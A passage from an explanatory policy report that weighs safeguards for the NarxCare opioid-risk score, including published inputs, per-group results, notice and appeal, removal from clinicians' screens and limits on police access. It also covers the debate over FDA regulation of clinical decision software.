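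**Publishing the inputs** would let patients and researchers find mistakes and settle disputes about what a score contains. The published list has to cover each state's version. Bamboo Health told Axios that four states had asked for the software to evaluate extra information, such as a patient's overdose history. Wang and colleagues found that a list of inputs is not enough to reproduce a score. Outsiders also need the formula and either the data or a way to run tests on them.

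**Results by group** would show whether false alarms or missed cases are more common among disabled people or Black patients, and would make the anti-discrimination rule easier to enforce. But a small state may have too few deaths to measure the differences reliably.

**Notice and appeal** would help patients whose records are wrong or misleading, such as a pet owner whose score includes their dog's medicines. KFF Health News compares a Narx Score's influence on prescribing to a credit score's influence on a loan. A US lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them, and they can dispute errors in the report. Patients lack these protections. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. People affected by such decisions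 generally have a right to human review. A similar test for medicine would be based on how clinicians used a score, not on whether its maker called it advisory.

An appeal that takes a month is little use to someone in withdrawal. Patients would need a quick second opinion and a temporary supply of medicine while they waited. Correcting errors in the record would not help a cancer patient whose many prescriptions are all genuine.

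**Removing the score from the screen** addresses automation bias most directly. Buonora and colleagues recommend that hospitals and pharmacies remove or flag unregulated tools, and that government-funded databases at least put a warning beside scores the FDA has not approved. Removal is the better choice for NarxCare. Clinicians would still see the coloured timeline, without a score that has performed poorly outside its training data. They might still overreact to a long list of prescriptions, but they could ask the patient about each one. A warning label would probably do less, for the same reasons as the advice not to use a score as the sole justification for a decision.

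**A ban on police access** is meant to reduce the fear that makes refusing to prescribe the safest choice for a doctor. *Dosing Discrimination* describes law enforcement sweeping prescription databases for "overprescribers" and patients whom the software rates as high-risk. Requiring a warrant based on other evidence would prevent these sweeps while still allowing investigations of doctors who sell prescriptions. Doctors would still risk lawsuits and action by medical boards, so some would remain cautious.

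**Using flags only to offer care** limits the damage from false positives. A written policy alone would be weak, since a doctor can't forget a score after seeing it. A clinic could send the flag to a nurse who offers naloxone or treatment and has no control over painkillers. The nurse would have to keep the score out of the shared record, where the prescriber would see it. Rhode Island similarly kept overdose forecasts away from police.

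Some errors will get past all these safeguards. In *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, Amer, Gittins and colleagues (2025) call for mandatory reporting of mistakes caused by AI tools. They acknowledge that clinicians may not recognise such mistakes and that nobody has settled whether manufacturers or an independent regulator should be responsible. Reports of refusals would be a practical start, because patients know when they have been refused, even if the doctor doesn't know the score was wrong.

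### Could strict rules delay useful tools?

Senator Bill Cassidy complained that FDA's 2022 guidance extended its authority over software without identifying safety concerns to justify it. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that he also said the guidance departed from the Cures Act. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, warned that companies might limit their software's functions to avoid device rules. He also doubted that FDA could examine the construction of every AI product in detail, and wanted Congress to modernise the system.

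A slow approval process could delay a tool that helps a clinic find untreated patients, and people could die in the meantime. It could also discourage developers from updating a model when the drug supply changes. But light regulation did not keep NarxCare current, since version 2 still appears to rely on data about deaths from 2013 to 2016.

Regulators can ask for evidence without inspecting every line of code. Wang and colleagues cite FDA's 2018 clearance of the Apple Watch's heart-rhythm feature, for which Apple supplied large clinical studies, descriptions of its data and results by demographic group. FDA also plans to finalise guidance on change control plans, which let a company get advance approval for specified updates. How strict the rules are could depend on what a flag leads to. A clinic that uses a score only to offer naloxone could start with a modest local test, while a company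 whose score appears beside every opioid prescription should first have to show that patients do better with it.
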